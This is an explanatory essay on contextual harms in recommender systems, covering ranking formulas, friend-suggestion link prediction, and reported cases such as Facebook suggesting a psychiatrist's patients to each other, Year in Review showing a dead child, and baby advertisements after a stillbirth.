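# Contextual harms in recommender systems and whether technical tuning can address them

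## How recommender systems use behaviour and when a harm depends on context

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items or people to show a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Social networks, news sites, music and video services, online shops and advertisers use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can show results without a query. It bases its predictions mostly on behavioural data, which are records of what users do, such as their clicks, viewing time, contacts, tags and follows.

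Such a record can be completely accurate and still leave out what an event or relationship means to the person. Facebook's People You May Know, which proposes new contacts, may suggest an abusive former partner to someone who fled them. A feature that revives old photographs may show a bereaved parent a cheerful picture of their dead child. These are contextual harms, which arise from the recipient's relationships, history or situation. The same recommendation would be harmless to another person, or to the same person at another time. Engineers can change many parts of a recommender while still basing its recommendations on data, but how many of these harms such changes could prevent depends on how the recommender works.

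### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description of the design that most large systems share. Human moderators and classifiers first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough procedure narrows a pool of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate. Many systems also compare the best candidates with one another, for instance to avoid showing ten videos on one topic in a row. The platform logs what the user does with the results and uses that log to make later predictions.

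X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow these steps in a working product. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The main timeline starts with about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from other accounts. Filters drop posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. A ranking model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the probability that the user will like, reply to or repost it. Further filters, when X turns them on, remove posts that a language model has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the software adds advertisements and suggested accounts.

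The newer code that X released in 2026 also uses behaviour to find posts from strangers. One neural network turns the user's features and history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers (an embedding), another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. X's engineers report that they removed every feature they had designed by hand, so a single large model now learns relevance from sequences of engagement.

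The score that orders the list is typically a weighted sum:

score(user, item) = Σ wₐ × P(action a | user, item)

Here P is the predicted probability that this user will take action *a* on this item, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. Likes and reposts carry positive weights. X also predicts blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. Suppose a like weighs 1, a reply 10 and a tap on "not interested" −20. Post A has predicted probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 for these actions, so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.10. Post B, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.13 and ranks first. If the company cuts the penalty to −5, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.145, so A ranks first even though no prediction has changed.

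Real weights can be just as uneven. Bekavac and Mayer report that, in Twitter's 2023 documentation, a reply was worth 27 likes, and a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author was worth 150. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* found that the same formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, and noted that platforms often adjust such weights. X did not publish the 30 weights behind its 2025 timeline, so outsiders can see which reactions the system predicts but not how much weight it gives each one.

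In this simple form, the weights are the same for every user. The particulars of a person's life can affect the sum only through the probabilities, which the model computes from the log. The sum also has no term for harm. Its negative terms represent predicted complaints, but a user who feels sick at a post may close the app without complaining.

### Scoring people instead of posts

Friend suggestions follow the same pattern with profiles in place of posts. The simplest score comes from research on link prediction, the problem of guessing which new ties will appear in a network. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, write it as

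score(x, y) = |Γ(x) ∩ Γ(y)|

where Γ(x) is the set of people with a tie to x. In words: count the contacts that x and y share. One refinement gives a shared contact more weight the fewer contacts that person has. On a social network this would favour pairs with a small circle in common, such as a family, over pairs who merely both know somebody popular. It would also favour two relatives who no longer speak.

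Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested measures of this kind on physicists who write papers together, using ties from 1994–96 to predict new ones in 1997–99. Several measures beat random guessing by factors of 40 to 50. But a random guess was right at most 0.48 percent of the time, so even a fiftyfold gain leaves more than three in four predictions wrong. They attribute this to many collaborations forming, or failing to form, for reasons outside the network. Such reasons only affect accuracy when the task is predicting co-authors, but among friends and relatives they may be why two people with forty shared contacts have no tie.

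Deployed systems use more than a count of shared contacts. *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, Meta's public description from December 2024, describes software that collects friends of friends and fellow group members, ranks them by likely engagement, and then filters out profiles that may break the site's rules. The signals include the ratio of mutual friends to total friends and whether the suggested person uploaded the user's contact details. The system also predicts whether the other person will accept a request. Snapchat's engineers used to find candidates mainly by following links in the friendship graph, but according to *GiGL* (2025), a search over learned embeddings is now the largest single source of candidates. Counting shared contacts is therefore a simplified model for teaching how current systems work, though the newer methods still learn largely from who is connected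 to whom.

### Implicit and explicit feedback

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a platform takes as a sign of interest although the user did not mean it as a message, such as watching a video to the end. Explicit feedback is a signal the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a block or a tap on "Not Interested". Systems rely on implicit feedback mainly because it is so plentiful. Stray and colleagues say that behavioural signals are many orders of magnitude more numerous than the responses surveys or paid annotation can supply, and that most users never use the controls. They also acknowledge that behaviour is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, and that it varies for irrelevant reasons. If older people read more slowly, a measure based on reading time will overstate how satisfied they are.

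Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when the company's older rules of thumb classed a video as a true interest, the survey answers agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the answers raised that figure to 63.2 percent and the share of true interests identified from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Meta now uses the model's output as an additional input to its ranking formula. In tests with over 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84 percent.

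That is a real gain from tuning, but explicit feedback still depends on implicit feedback. The answers are, in Meta's words, "extremely sparse", so the model extends them to everyone else by using the main system's behavioural predictions as inputs. The question is also about interest, so a viewer who was badly upset by a video might still answer 5.

Predictions of dislike also rely on past behaviour. Meta's June 2026 description, *Facebook Reels AI system*, lists the main signals used to predict whether a user will hide a reel: the reels the user recently liked, watched, shared or commented on; how well the reel matches topics the user tends to watch; and the authors involved.

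### What makes a harm contextual

Some content, such as a video of a killing, is bad for almost anyone, so a platform can label it once and withhold it from everybody. In a contextual harm, the item itself may be harmless. Stray and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are fine individually but may be dangerous in an endless stream for a person with an eating disorder. They describe inferring how a particular user will *relate* to an item, rather than analysing the item alone, as an open challenge.

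An irrelevant suggestion, such as a lawnmower advertisement shown to someone who lives in a flat, merely wastes a moment of attention. Contextual harms, by contrast, often come from suggestions that score as highly relevant on the system's own measures, such as a suggested contact whom the user does know.

Contextual harm also differs from unfairness to a group. In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) sorted 172 works into five families of harm, including unequal allocation of resources and service that works worse for some identities. Auditors can look for unequal service by comparing groups, but a recommender with identical error rates for every group could still distress someone over a brother's death. The two kinds of harm overlap, since survivors of violence and people with an illness are also groups. Shelby and colleagues hold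 that technical fixes alone cannot remedy harms that technology and social life produce together. Their claim is about algorithmic systems in general, so it leaves open how much a fix could do in a given case.

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, start from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of a harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake. Feinberg distinguishes harms from "hurts" and "offences", which are unpleasant but do not impede any interest. A moment's sadness at an old photograph is a hurt, while weeks of lost sleep and having to leave the site where one's relatives share their news are harms. Diberardino and colleagues also consider it relevant whether a person can walk away from the unpleasant thing, which is hard to do when it arrives unasked among messages from friends.

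They also report resistance to the idea that harm depends on context. Johansson and Risberg point out that a person can be tall compared with colleagues and short compared with basketball players, but that whether an event harmed her does not vary with the comparison in this way. Contextual harm is compatible with this objection, because it requires only that facts about the recipient partly determine whether an event sets back their interests. For example, penicillin harms people who are allergic to it.

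A wrong, in Feinberg's sense, is unjust treatment, and it can occur with or without harm. A justified layoff harms an employee without wronging them. A hiring program that rejects an applicant for belonging to a protected class wrongs that applicant, even if they have already accepted a better job. Suppose a site shows a man the restaurant where he proposed to his wife, the day after her death, when nobody at the company could have known. The recommendation harms him, but arguably no one has wronged him. If he reports it and the site still shows it every spring, the company has much less of an excuse. A company that exploits a stranger's phone number without permission may wrong that person even if nothing bad ever comes of it. Tuning that reduces the number of painful suggestions reduces harm, but it may not address wrongs that cause no harm.

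### Four gaps between record and meaning

The meaning of an event can go missing in different ways, and each would need a different repair.

The context that makes a recommendation harmful may never have been recorded. For example, Ana might cut ties with her business partner after he empties their joint account. If they quarrel in an office and over the phone, the site will have a record of their 31 shared contacts but not of the quarrel.

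Even a complete record of behaviour can fit opposite meanings. Two men who each watch the same video of a motorcycle crash three times, to the end, have identical viewing times, even if one loves racing and the other lost a brother in such a crash.

Behaviour data can be accurate when it is recorded, but its meaning can change later. For example, a runner might like marathon videos for two years because she genuinely enjoys them, then have to stop running because of a heart condition. Her feed may still offer her a new training plan every morning based on those old likes.

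The meaning of a record may also concern someone other than the user who made it. Suppose Tom uploads his address book, which contains the number of Ines, a former neighbour who moved away to escape his attention. The upload accurately records what is in Tom's phone, but its meaning depends on why Ines moved away, and she did nothing on the site that could be logged.

One case can fall into several of these gaps at once. Ines's fear is unrecorded, like Ana's quarrel, but a form that let Ana report her quarrel would not address the upload, because Ines has never heard of it.

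### The levers of technical tuning

Technical tuning means changing a recommender's data, features, objective, weights, filters or user controls while still recommending from data. Which of the four gaps can each of these changes close?

New data and features seem the most direct way to supply a fact that a system hasn't recorded, and Meta's survey shows that a company can collect information missing from its logs. The facts at issue here, however, are more intimate than a taste in videos. Stray and colleagues note that privacy is a reason for a platform not to try to infer whether a user has a disease, even when knowing would help the user. Features that favour recent behaviour might help the runner, but only if she does something new that the system can record.

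Engineers can also change the objective, which is the quantity the system maximises, or the weights within it. Stray and colleagues describe a method from Singh and co-workers that lowers the share of "unhealthy" items in the feeds of the users who receive the most of them. The method improved both the average and the worst cases. But somebody has to label the items first, and a diet video then has the same label for everyone. Changing the weights alone also cannot distinguish the two men with the crash video. If their records are identical, the system has no data from which to infer a difference, so it gives both men the same scores.

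Filters apply fixed rules. X's software, for example, removes posts by authors the user has blocked or muted and posts containing words the user has muted, whatever their score. This makes filters reliable in the cases their rules cover, but they can miss other unwanted content. If a mutual friend posted a photograph of a blocked person without naming him, it would pass the filter because he is not its author. Meta's filter on friend suggestions looks for profiles that break the site's rules, so it would miss Ana's former partner if he has never broken one.

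User controls let affected people supply context that their behavioural data lacks. On Facebook, a user can dismiss a suggested person, see the whole set of suggestions less often, or limit friend requests to friends of friends. But users usually have to see the painful item first, then guess what the control will do and for how long. Stray and colleagues report that many people do not know such controls exist or find them hard to use. They also cite an experiment in which users were more satisfied with a system that had controls, even though the controls worked at random. Satisfaction with a control is therefore poor evidence that it changes what users see.

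## Reported incidents involving friend suggestions, memories and advertisements

Most of what the public knows about contextual harm comes from people who wrote about what a site had shown them or described it to a journalist. These accounts are good evidence that the harm happened, and they often include enough detail to suggest which data were responsible. But they are not enough to estimate how common the harm is, because people don't usually publicize suggestions that were merely dull. They also rarely establish the cause, because only the company can look up why its software chose a particular face or advertisement, and companies seldom publish that information.

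### A psychiatrist's patients

In the summer of 2015, a small-town psychiatrist noticed that Facebook's People You May Know was suggesting her patients as friends. The journalist Kashmir Hill called her Lisa in Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016). Lisa used Facebook mostly to reply to event invitations. She had not befriended her patients there or looked up their profiles, and she said she had never shared her phone contacts with the site.

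A patient in his thirties, a snowboarder, showed Lisa his own list of suggested friends. Facebook usually suggested people his age who liked extreme sports, but now it was suggesting a 70-year-old man with a walker and someone with cerebral palsy. He guessed that they were her patients too. Lisa recognised some of them but could not tell him without breaking confidentiality. Another patient learned the full name of someone she knew only from the office elevator when Facebook suggested that person as a friend. Lisa also treated people with HIV, people who had attempted suicide and women in violent relationships.

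Lisa thought location data explained the suggestions, because she had logged in to Facebook at the office. Facebook told Hill that it had used location for friend suggestions only in a brief, city-level test. Hill then found another possible explanation. Lisa had at some point given Facebook her mobile number, which her patients probably had in their phones. If they had let Facebook copy their contacts, the software could have linked them all through her.

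Hill called this a guess, and Facebook's spokesman could not confirm it. He said the company needed information from the people involved to explain any one suggestion. Lisa could not put Hill in touch with her patients because of confidentiality, which was also why the suggestions were so alarming, so the case stayed unsolved.

### How uploaded contacts can link strangers

Days after Hill's story, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver set out the suspected route in general terms. In the example that Weaver (2016), in *Facebook and Discovering Your Sensitive Contacts in Two Easy Steps*, used, it works like this:

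1. Alice and Carol, who have never met, both save Bob's phone number.
2. Each of them lets Facebook copy the contacts from her phone.
3. Facebook's software finds Bob's number in both lists.
4. It suggests Carol to Alice as a possible friend.

This is the shared-contact score from link prediction with phone numbers in place of friends. If N(x) is the set of numbers in the contacts that x has uploaded, then

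score(Alice, Carol) = |N(Alice) ∩ N(Carol)|

and one shared number is enough to raise the score above zero. The refinement that gives more weight to a rarer shared contact would make matters worse here. A pizzeria's number sits in thousands of phones and so would count for little, while a psychiatrist's number sits in relatively few and would count for a lot.

Weaver objects that the method confuses a one-sided, private record with a public relationship. Both people have to agree to a Facebook friendship, but Alice can save Bob's number without his knowledge. The link can also run in different directions, and the direction determines who would have to act to break it.

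| Who has whose number | Whose uploads create the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carol both have Bob's | Alice's and Carol's | Two patients of one psychiatrist |
| Bob has both Alice's and Carol's | Bob's alone | A man with a wife and a mistress |
| Alice has Bob's, and Bob has Carol's | Alice's and Bob's | A stranger who looks for Bob's contacts |

Weaver thought that an attacker could exploit this. In his scenario, a reporter named Mallory obtains a list of congressmen's private numbers, opens a fake Facebook account for each number, and uploads only that number to it. If Facebook then suggests Carol to the account that holds Bob's number, Weaver concludes that Bob has Carol in his phone. The connection alone could be sensitive, because Carol might be a specialist doctor, a mistress or a journalist who relies on anonymous sources. But Weaver's first example does not quite support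 the conclusion that Bob has Carol's number. In that example, the software links people who both have Bob's number, so the suggestion might mean only that Carol has Bob's. Mallory would learn that the two are probably connected, but not which of them had saved the other's number.

Facebook's engineers apparently saw the danger early. In a history of the feature published by Gizmodo in 2018, Hill quotes a person familiar with the team's early work on its golden rule: "Don't suggest the mistress to the wife". The engineers therefore avoided suggestions that relied solely on two steps through a contact book. They could apply this restriction without knowing who was having an affair or seeing a psychiatrist. It also blocks harmless suggestions of the same type, but it would probably have protected Lisa's patients if her number was all that linked them.

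Hill suspected that Facebook had since dropped the rule. In 2017 the site suggested that Hill befriend Rebecca Porter, a great-aunt she had never heard of from an estranged branch of her family. Nobody who connected the two women in real life was on Facebook. Hill eventually worked out that Porter and Hill's stepmother, who was Hill's Facebook friend, both had contact details for another member of the Porter family. Facebook could have linked Hill to Porter this way even if that relative had no account, but it did not confirm that it had.

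*Facebook Is Giving Advertisers Access to Your Shadow Contact Information* (Hill, 2018) describes a test of one part of the theory. Hill aimed an advertisement at the office landline number of Alan Mislove, a computer scientist who studies privacy and had agreed to take part. Mislove had never given Facebook the number, but he saw the advertisement within hours. Facebook could therefore connect a person's account with a number that the person had not supplied. The test concerned advertising, so it does not establish that friend suggestions used such numbers in the same way.

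Weaver noted that Facebook could stop the public leak by ignoring one-sided phone links, although it would still hold the information. Lisa said she had uploaded nothing, which would make all her links one-sided. A psychiatrist who had uploaded her patients' numbers would have two-sided links with them, so this version of the rule would not protect the patients.

Strict limits on contact data would remove some friend suggestions that people welcome, which would also slow Facebook's growth. In a 2010 talk that Hill's history describes, Lars Backstrom, the engineer then in charge of the feature, credited it with a significant share of all new friendships on Facebook and said that people with more friends use the site more.

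### A sex worker's clients

*How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* (Hill, Gizmodo, 2017) describes a case that contact books do not explain as easily. A sex worker identified by the pseudonym Leila used her legal name and an academic email address for her Facebook account. For sex work she used a different name, email address and phone number, none of which she had given to Facebook. Facebook still suggested some of her regular clients as friends, under their real names. She feared that it was also showing them her real name, which could expose her to arrest or a stalker. Other sex workers told her in private support groups that the same thing had happened to them.

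Leila suspected that Facebook had linked her to her clients through other apps on her phone or through its location. Facebook denied using either for friend suggestions. A spokesman had told Hill that the feature used more than 100 signals, but the company would not say which ones had made the link. A contact book containing both of her numbers could have connected her two identities, but no one established that such a book existed. The incident report shows that separate email addresses and phone numbers did not keep her identities apart, but it does not establish why.

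Ela Darling, a pornographic actress, said that Facebook recommended her private account to fans, some of whom then harassed her and tried to track down her family. She deleted the account. She also worried that Facebook would recommend her professional account to relatives who did not know about her work, so every few weeks she searched the site for her family's surnames and blocked any new accounts.

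Hill asked why users could not simply opt out. "An opt out is not something we think people would find useful", the spokesman replied, adding that most people like to hear when somebody they know joins. He then described an undocumented way to stay out of other people's suggestions, which was to block all friend requests. He retracted this a day after publication because most users did not have that setting, and it would not have hidden them anyway. Facebook also told Hill that it had fallen short and would do better, but it announced no specific change.

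The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Hill's story about the psychiatrist as *Incident 406* and the one about the sex workers as *Incident 408*. Each entry rests on a single press report, so a count of such entries would reflect what journalists chose to investigate more than how often the software exposes people.

### A survivor shown her attacker

In The Daily Dot's *Facebook wants to connect me with my rapist* (2017), a woman describes how Facebook's friend suggestions included the man who had raped her two decades earlier. She had moved to another state to get away from him. Seeing his face on a Tuesday morning made her physically ill, and she did not fully recover from the depression that followed until Sunday. Her reaction went well beyond what Feinberg would class as a passing hurt.

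Shared friends are the most likely explanation, but her account does not establish this. She points out that about 70 percent of survivors know their attacker and so probably have friends in common with him. The poet Kevin Kantor, whose similar experience appears in Hill's history, had three friends in common with the man who had raped him. Any score that counts shared contacts would rate the man a better suggestion because of those three friends, since data about the friendships would not record the crime.

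Facebook took weeks to answer the Daily Dot writer. In almost the same words it had used for Leila's case, it listed ways to block people, moderate comments, control location sharing and report abuse. It also mentioned its work with NNEDV, a network of organisations against domestic violence. It did not explain the suggestion or promise to change the feature. Blocking the man in advance might have prevented the encounter, but she would have had to look for his profile first.

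### What Facebook confirmed and which controls Meta now offers

Facebook gave the fullest official account from this period in June 2018, in answers to the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked in writing about People You May Know after hearings on the company's use of data, and had cited the psychiatrists' clients. Facebook confirmed that suggestions drew on mutual friends, shared groups, tags in the same photo, schools and workplaces, and contacts that users had uploaded. It said it did not use data from brokers. It did not say whether two people could be suggested to each other because both had the same number in their phones, as Hill and Weaver had inferred.

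Blumenthal also asked whether the feature had *ever* used location. Facebook answered that it "uses country-level location" but did not mention the city-level test it had told Hill about two years earlier. When he asked whether users could opt out, Facebook referred him to its list of signals, where the only relevant sentence says that users can delete the contacts they have uploaded. A patient could therefore withdraw her own address book, but Lisa could not withdraw her number from anyone else's.

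Meta's 2024 description of the system confirms that its signals include whether the suggested person uploaded the user's contact details. That would fit Facebook's suggestion of patients to Lisa, since they probably had her number. It does not explain the suggestion of one patient to another, where neither had the other's number, so Weaver's route remains an inference. Meta also lists the estimated strength of the suggested person's ties to current and former friends, so a friendship can still affect suggestions after it ends. The description's only predictions are about whether people will send or accept friend requests, and none are about whether a suggestion will frighten someone.

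The controls are better than those Hill found in 2017. A user who accepts friend requests only from friends of friends now appears in suggestions only to friends of friends. If the setting works as Meta describes, it would hide Leila from clients with whom she had no friends in common, and most of Lisa's patients from one another. It would have done less for Kantor, who had three friends in common with his attacker. The setting also limits only who sees the user, and the Daily Dot writer's problem was a suggestion shown to her. She could have dismissed it only after seeing the man's face, and choosing to see suggestions less often would only have made it less likely to appear. Meta's description does not mention a way to turn suggestions off.

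### Facebook's 2014 Year in Review

On 24 December 2014, Facebook invited the web designer Eric Meyer to create a Year in Review, an album of highlights that users could share with friends. The invitation showed a photograph of his daughter Rebecca under the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" She had died that June on her sixth birthday, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014).

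The essay Meyer wrote that day, *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014), made the case famous. He had avoided creating an album because he knew what sort of year he had had. Facebook made a preview for him anyway and kept showing it against different party backgrounds. He knew that he could hide it using a drop-down menu, but thought that many people would not know this.

Meyer assumed that the software had picked the photograph for its many likes, and he noted that code cannot easily distinguish a picture people like because it is hilarious from one they like because it is heartbreaking. PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) reported that the feature selected posts by engagement. This case is clearer than the friend suggestions because the picture, the caption and the signal probably used for selection were all visible. A like is explicit feedback,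 but on a photograph of a dead child it may express condolence, and it is counted the same as any other like.

One reader who commented on the essay thought a simple filter would be enough. Facebook could reject any photograph if words such as "sorry" or "condolences" appeared in at least a tenth of its comments. This would catch many memorial posts but miss pictures whose meaning changed later. Another commenter's preview showed him on holiday with his wife and a man they had met there. She had since left him for that man, but friends who commented at the time would have had no reason to offer condolences.

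The filter would also remove pictures that some people want. A woman whose father had died wrote that her album began and ended with photographs of the two of them. It startled and hurt her, but she shared it because it was true to her year. Another woman complained that her album started in the spring, as though her mother's death in February had not happened. These blog comments are unverified, but they suggest that one rule about sad photographs is unlikely to suit everyone.

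Neither of Meyer's own two proposals required the software to recognise grief. He proposed that Facebook show no picture until it knew that the user wanted to look back at the year, and that it first ask whether they would like a preview, with the options of being asked again later or never. He doubted that any system could reliably detect who wanted a review, but thought that asking was easy. The question may still remind a bereaved father of the past year, but he can decline the preview without being shown his daughter's face.

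Jonathan Gheller, the product manager for Year in Review, wrote to Meyer privately to apologise before newspapers took up the story. Many readers blamed young, privileged programmers who had never suffered. Meyer (2014), in *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, rejected this and described a similar case. ThinkUp, a small service that analysed people's social media activity, had sent him a cheerful message about his most popular link on Twitter, which was to Rebecca's obituary. He knew ThinkUp's two founders and considered them among the most caring people he had met. He thought both teams had made the same ordinary design mistake of assuming that the post with the most easily counted responses was good news. Some commenters replied that he was too forgiving and that a company of Facebook's size could have foreseen bad years by testing the feature on a wider range of people. These views can both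 be right, since a mistake that is common in the industry may still be easy to foresee.

Meyer spoke with Facebook's design and content teams in spring 2015. That December, in *A “Year in Review” Review*, Meyer (2015) called the new edition a significant step forward. It was more restrained and did not assume that the year had been wonderful. He also found that the wording of On This Day, a related feature that revives old posts, had become more sensitive. He describes changes in tone and presentation but reports none in how the software selected photographs, and he gives no figures on whether fewer people were upset. He was also judging the work of people he had advised. His praise is good evidence that Facebook responded, but weaker evidence that the response spared other parents similar distress.

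### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, was in her eighth month of pregnancy in late 2018 when her son died in the womb. When she came home from the hospital, she still saw advertisements for maternity clothes and nursery decorations on her social media accounts. She wrote an open letter to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and the credit-reporting company Experian.

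Brockell could see why the companies had thought she was pregnant. According to The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018), she had used hashtags such as #30weekspregnant and #babybump and clicked on a few advertisements for maternity wear. But Fox News' *Woman who endured stillbirth pleads with tech companies to cease baby ads* quotes her list of later signs. She had searched for "baby not moving", gone three days without posting, which was unusual for her, and then posted an announcement containing the word "stillborn", to which friends responded with some 200 teardrop emoticons. She argued that if the companies' algorithms could work out that she was pregnant, they could work out that her baby had died.

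Part of the answer may be that no single company had the whole list. Google would have had the searches, and Brockell shared the news on Twitter, according to the BBC's *Bereaved mother criticises Facebook over baby ads*. The privacy objection to inferring illness also applies to inferring a stillbirth. Brockell had a good reply. She had never asked for pregnancy advertisements, so companies that had started showing them because of what she shared should be able to stop in the same way. The software would not have to be certain, because a woman with a healthy baby loses very little if it wrongly stops showing her pram advertisements.

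She tried to correct the system by clicking to hide an advertisement and giving the reason that it was not relevant to her. She then saw advertisements for nursing bras, strollers and help with babies' sleep. "I was trying to teach it that I wasn't pregnant anymore", she says in BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies To*, but the system seemed to have classified her as having given birth. This is plausible, because a woman who no longer needs maternity wear has usually had a baby. Alternatively, advertisers may aim strollers and nursing bras at any woman so late in pregnancy, in which case her clicks had no effect. Facebook published nothing that would show which explanation is correct.

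Rob Goldman, Facebook's head of advertising, apologised and told Brockell about a setting that hid advertisements on certain topics, which at the time were alcohol, pets and parenting. She already knew about the setting but, in the confusion of grief, had failed to find it a few days earlier. After she found it and hid parenting advertisements, Facebook showed her one about adoption.

A month earlier, another bereaved mother, Anna England-Kerr, had written to Facebook about the same setting. After her daughter Clara was stillborn, she had hidden parenting advertisements, removed every interest connected with babies, family or the home, and reported individual advertisements as irrelevant. She still saw advertisements for baby products for months. Facebook told her the cause, which is unusual among these cases. Romain's *This Mom Says Facebook "Taunted" Her After Her Stillbirth With Parenting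 Ads* reports that the company had found a bug and a problem with the machine-learning models behind the setting. It had fixed the bug and was still improving the models.

The setting relied on software to recognise which advertisements were about parenting, and the software made mistakes. Brockell saw an adoption advertisement after Facebook had announced the fix, but this does not prove that the fix failed. The models may have missed the advertisement, or Facebook may not have counted adoption as parenting. A user who has hidden the topic cannot tell which happened, but engineers would correct the first by improving the models and the second by widening the definition.

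A painful message is not necessarily the work of a recommender. Experian had emailed Brockell to urge her to "finish registering your baby" for credit tracking, though she said she had never started registering. Experian apologised for the timing and told Fox News that the email was not based on marketing data, but did not say what had prompted it.

Brockell received many messages from other bereaved parents, and she noted that there are about 24,000 stillbirths a year in the United States. Roughly that many families might be exposed to such advertisements each year. Only the advertising companies could count how many families actually see them, and for how long.

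### Breakup videos on TikTok

A more recent report concerns a stream of videos that would each do little harm alone. For *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken*, published in *The New York Times* in July 2026, Jonathan Wolfe interviewed people whose feeds had filled with videos about heartbreak. One of them, Jasmine Barnett, an accountant in Atlanta, had left her boyfriend about two years earlier. Within days, Wolfe reports, TikTok had replaced her usual comedy and fitness clips with videos about breakups. She was glad of them at first, but after several weeks she wanted to move on. Videos of weeping women and of tarot readers offering insights into her former partner kept appearing, even though she tried several times to block them.

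TikTok ranks videos partly by how long people watch, how fast they scroll and what they like, share or comment on. Lingering on a few breakup videos in the first days could have started the stream, and her continued watching could have kept it going. The early signals were accurate because she wanted the videos then, but they became misleading when she began to recover. If sad videos still held her attention after that, the software would probably have kept recommending them. This reconstruction fits what she remembers, but nobody compared it with her viewing history, and TikTok declined to comment.

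The company had acknowledged the general problem in 2021, when it said that a breakup video might reinforce a bad experience for somebody whose relationship had just ended. It said it had designed its main feed to interrupt repetitive patterns and had experimented with ways to avoid clusters of videos that are fine individually. Barnett's experience about three years later suggests that these measures did not protect everyone, but one person's feed cannot show whether they reduced such clusters overall. The article also does not specify which controls she tried, so readers cannot tell whether they were broken or weak. Researchers have since tested buttons such as "Not Interested" with scripted accounts, which removes that uncertainty.

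Instagram users described similar feeds, and Meta pointed Wolfe to tools that block posts with chosen words, such as "breakup", in their captions or hashtags. It had also announced a tool in December 2025 that lets Instagram users see and edit the topics the company thinks they care about. A word filter will miss an uncaptioned video of someone crying to music. An editable list of topics comes closer to what Barnett needed, since she could have removed the subject once she no longer wanted to see it.

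The specialists Wolfe consulted think that such feeds can prolong grief. Michael Rich, who founded the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, compared them to repeatedly ripping off a scab. This is a clinical judgement about a plausible mechanism, and the article cites no experiment comparing people with and without these videos. The users disagreed about the effects. Jason Salem, who watched for hours a day on Instagram and YouTube, thought the videos had slowed his recovery and soured his view of dating. Ana Ruiz said they had helped her understand what was wrong with her relationship and cope with its end. Keeping breakup videos from everyone newly single would have spared Salem, but it would also have deprived Ruiz and, for the first few weeks, Barnett of videos they found helpful.

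## Interview studies of people shown painful content

People who publish an essay about a painful recommendation, or tell a journalist about it, have usually had an extreme experience. Interviewers can also reach people with more ordinary experiences, ask them all similar questions and find out what they did afterwards. The answers still depend on memory, and participants can only guess why the software recommended a particular item.

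### Reminders of a former partner

Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, interviewed 19 adults in the United States, aged 19 to 46, about upsetting encounters on Facebook with content about a former partner. They recruited through public posts on social media and a university class. Everyone they interviewed had reported such an encounter, so the study cannot show how many separated people have them. The encounters happened between six days and five years after the breakup.

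Six participants saw the content in News Feed, Facebook's main stream of posts. One woman found a two-day-old announcement of her ex-girlfriend's new relationship at the top of her feed. Her friends had already liked it, so she also learned that they had known before she did. Facebook ranked posts partly by reactions, so those likes may have helped keep the announcement at the top.

Ten interviewees were upset by something they saw in On This Day, a Facebook feature that showed users posts from the same date in earlier years and was later merged into Memories. A man going through a divorce saw an old message in which his wife called him the best husband ever. Another man had scrolled back through his timeline and deleted everything he could find about his former partner. On This Day then showed him items that had never been on the timeline but were still part of his profile.

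Eleven participants came across a former partner in shared spaces, such as comment threads, groups and event pages. One man saw his ex-boyfriend, who was no longer his Facebook friend, commenting on a mutual friend's picture. The comment was harmless, but the ex's presence upset him because it made him feel unwelcome there. Better ranking would not necessarily have helped, since anyone who opened the picture could read the comments. A block would have hidden the comment, because blocking hides each person from the other, whereas unfriending does not.

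### The social periphery

One woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends. Her ex-husband's new girlfriend was still married to a woman, and People You May Know began to suggest the wife's relatives. The participant said she could have understood a suggestion based on 14 mutual friends, but there were none.

If she was right, a score that only counts shared contacts would have been zero, so Facebook must have used some other link. Nobody established what it was, but it could have been a phone number in somebody's uploaded address book or a friendship that had since ended.

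Pinter and colleagues use the term *social periphery* for the relatives, friends, groups and photos around a relationship that stay in the data after it ends. Facebook's tools treat a breakup as a matter between two people. They can remove the direct link between the two, but the periphery still connects them.

The periphery can make a bad suggestion stronger over time. Suppose Maya divorces Leo and blocks him but stays friends with 12 of his relatives and friends. Leo's new partner, Nora, at first shares no contacts with Maya, but over the next year she befriends nine of the 12. Her shared-contact score with Maya rises from 0 to 9, so as Nora takes Maya's place in the family, the software rates her a better suggestion for Maya.

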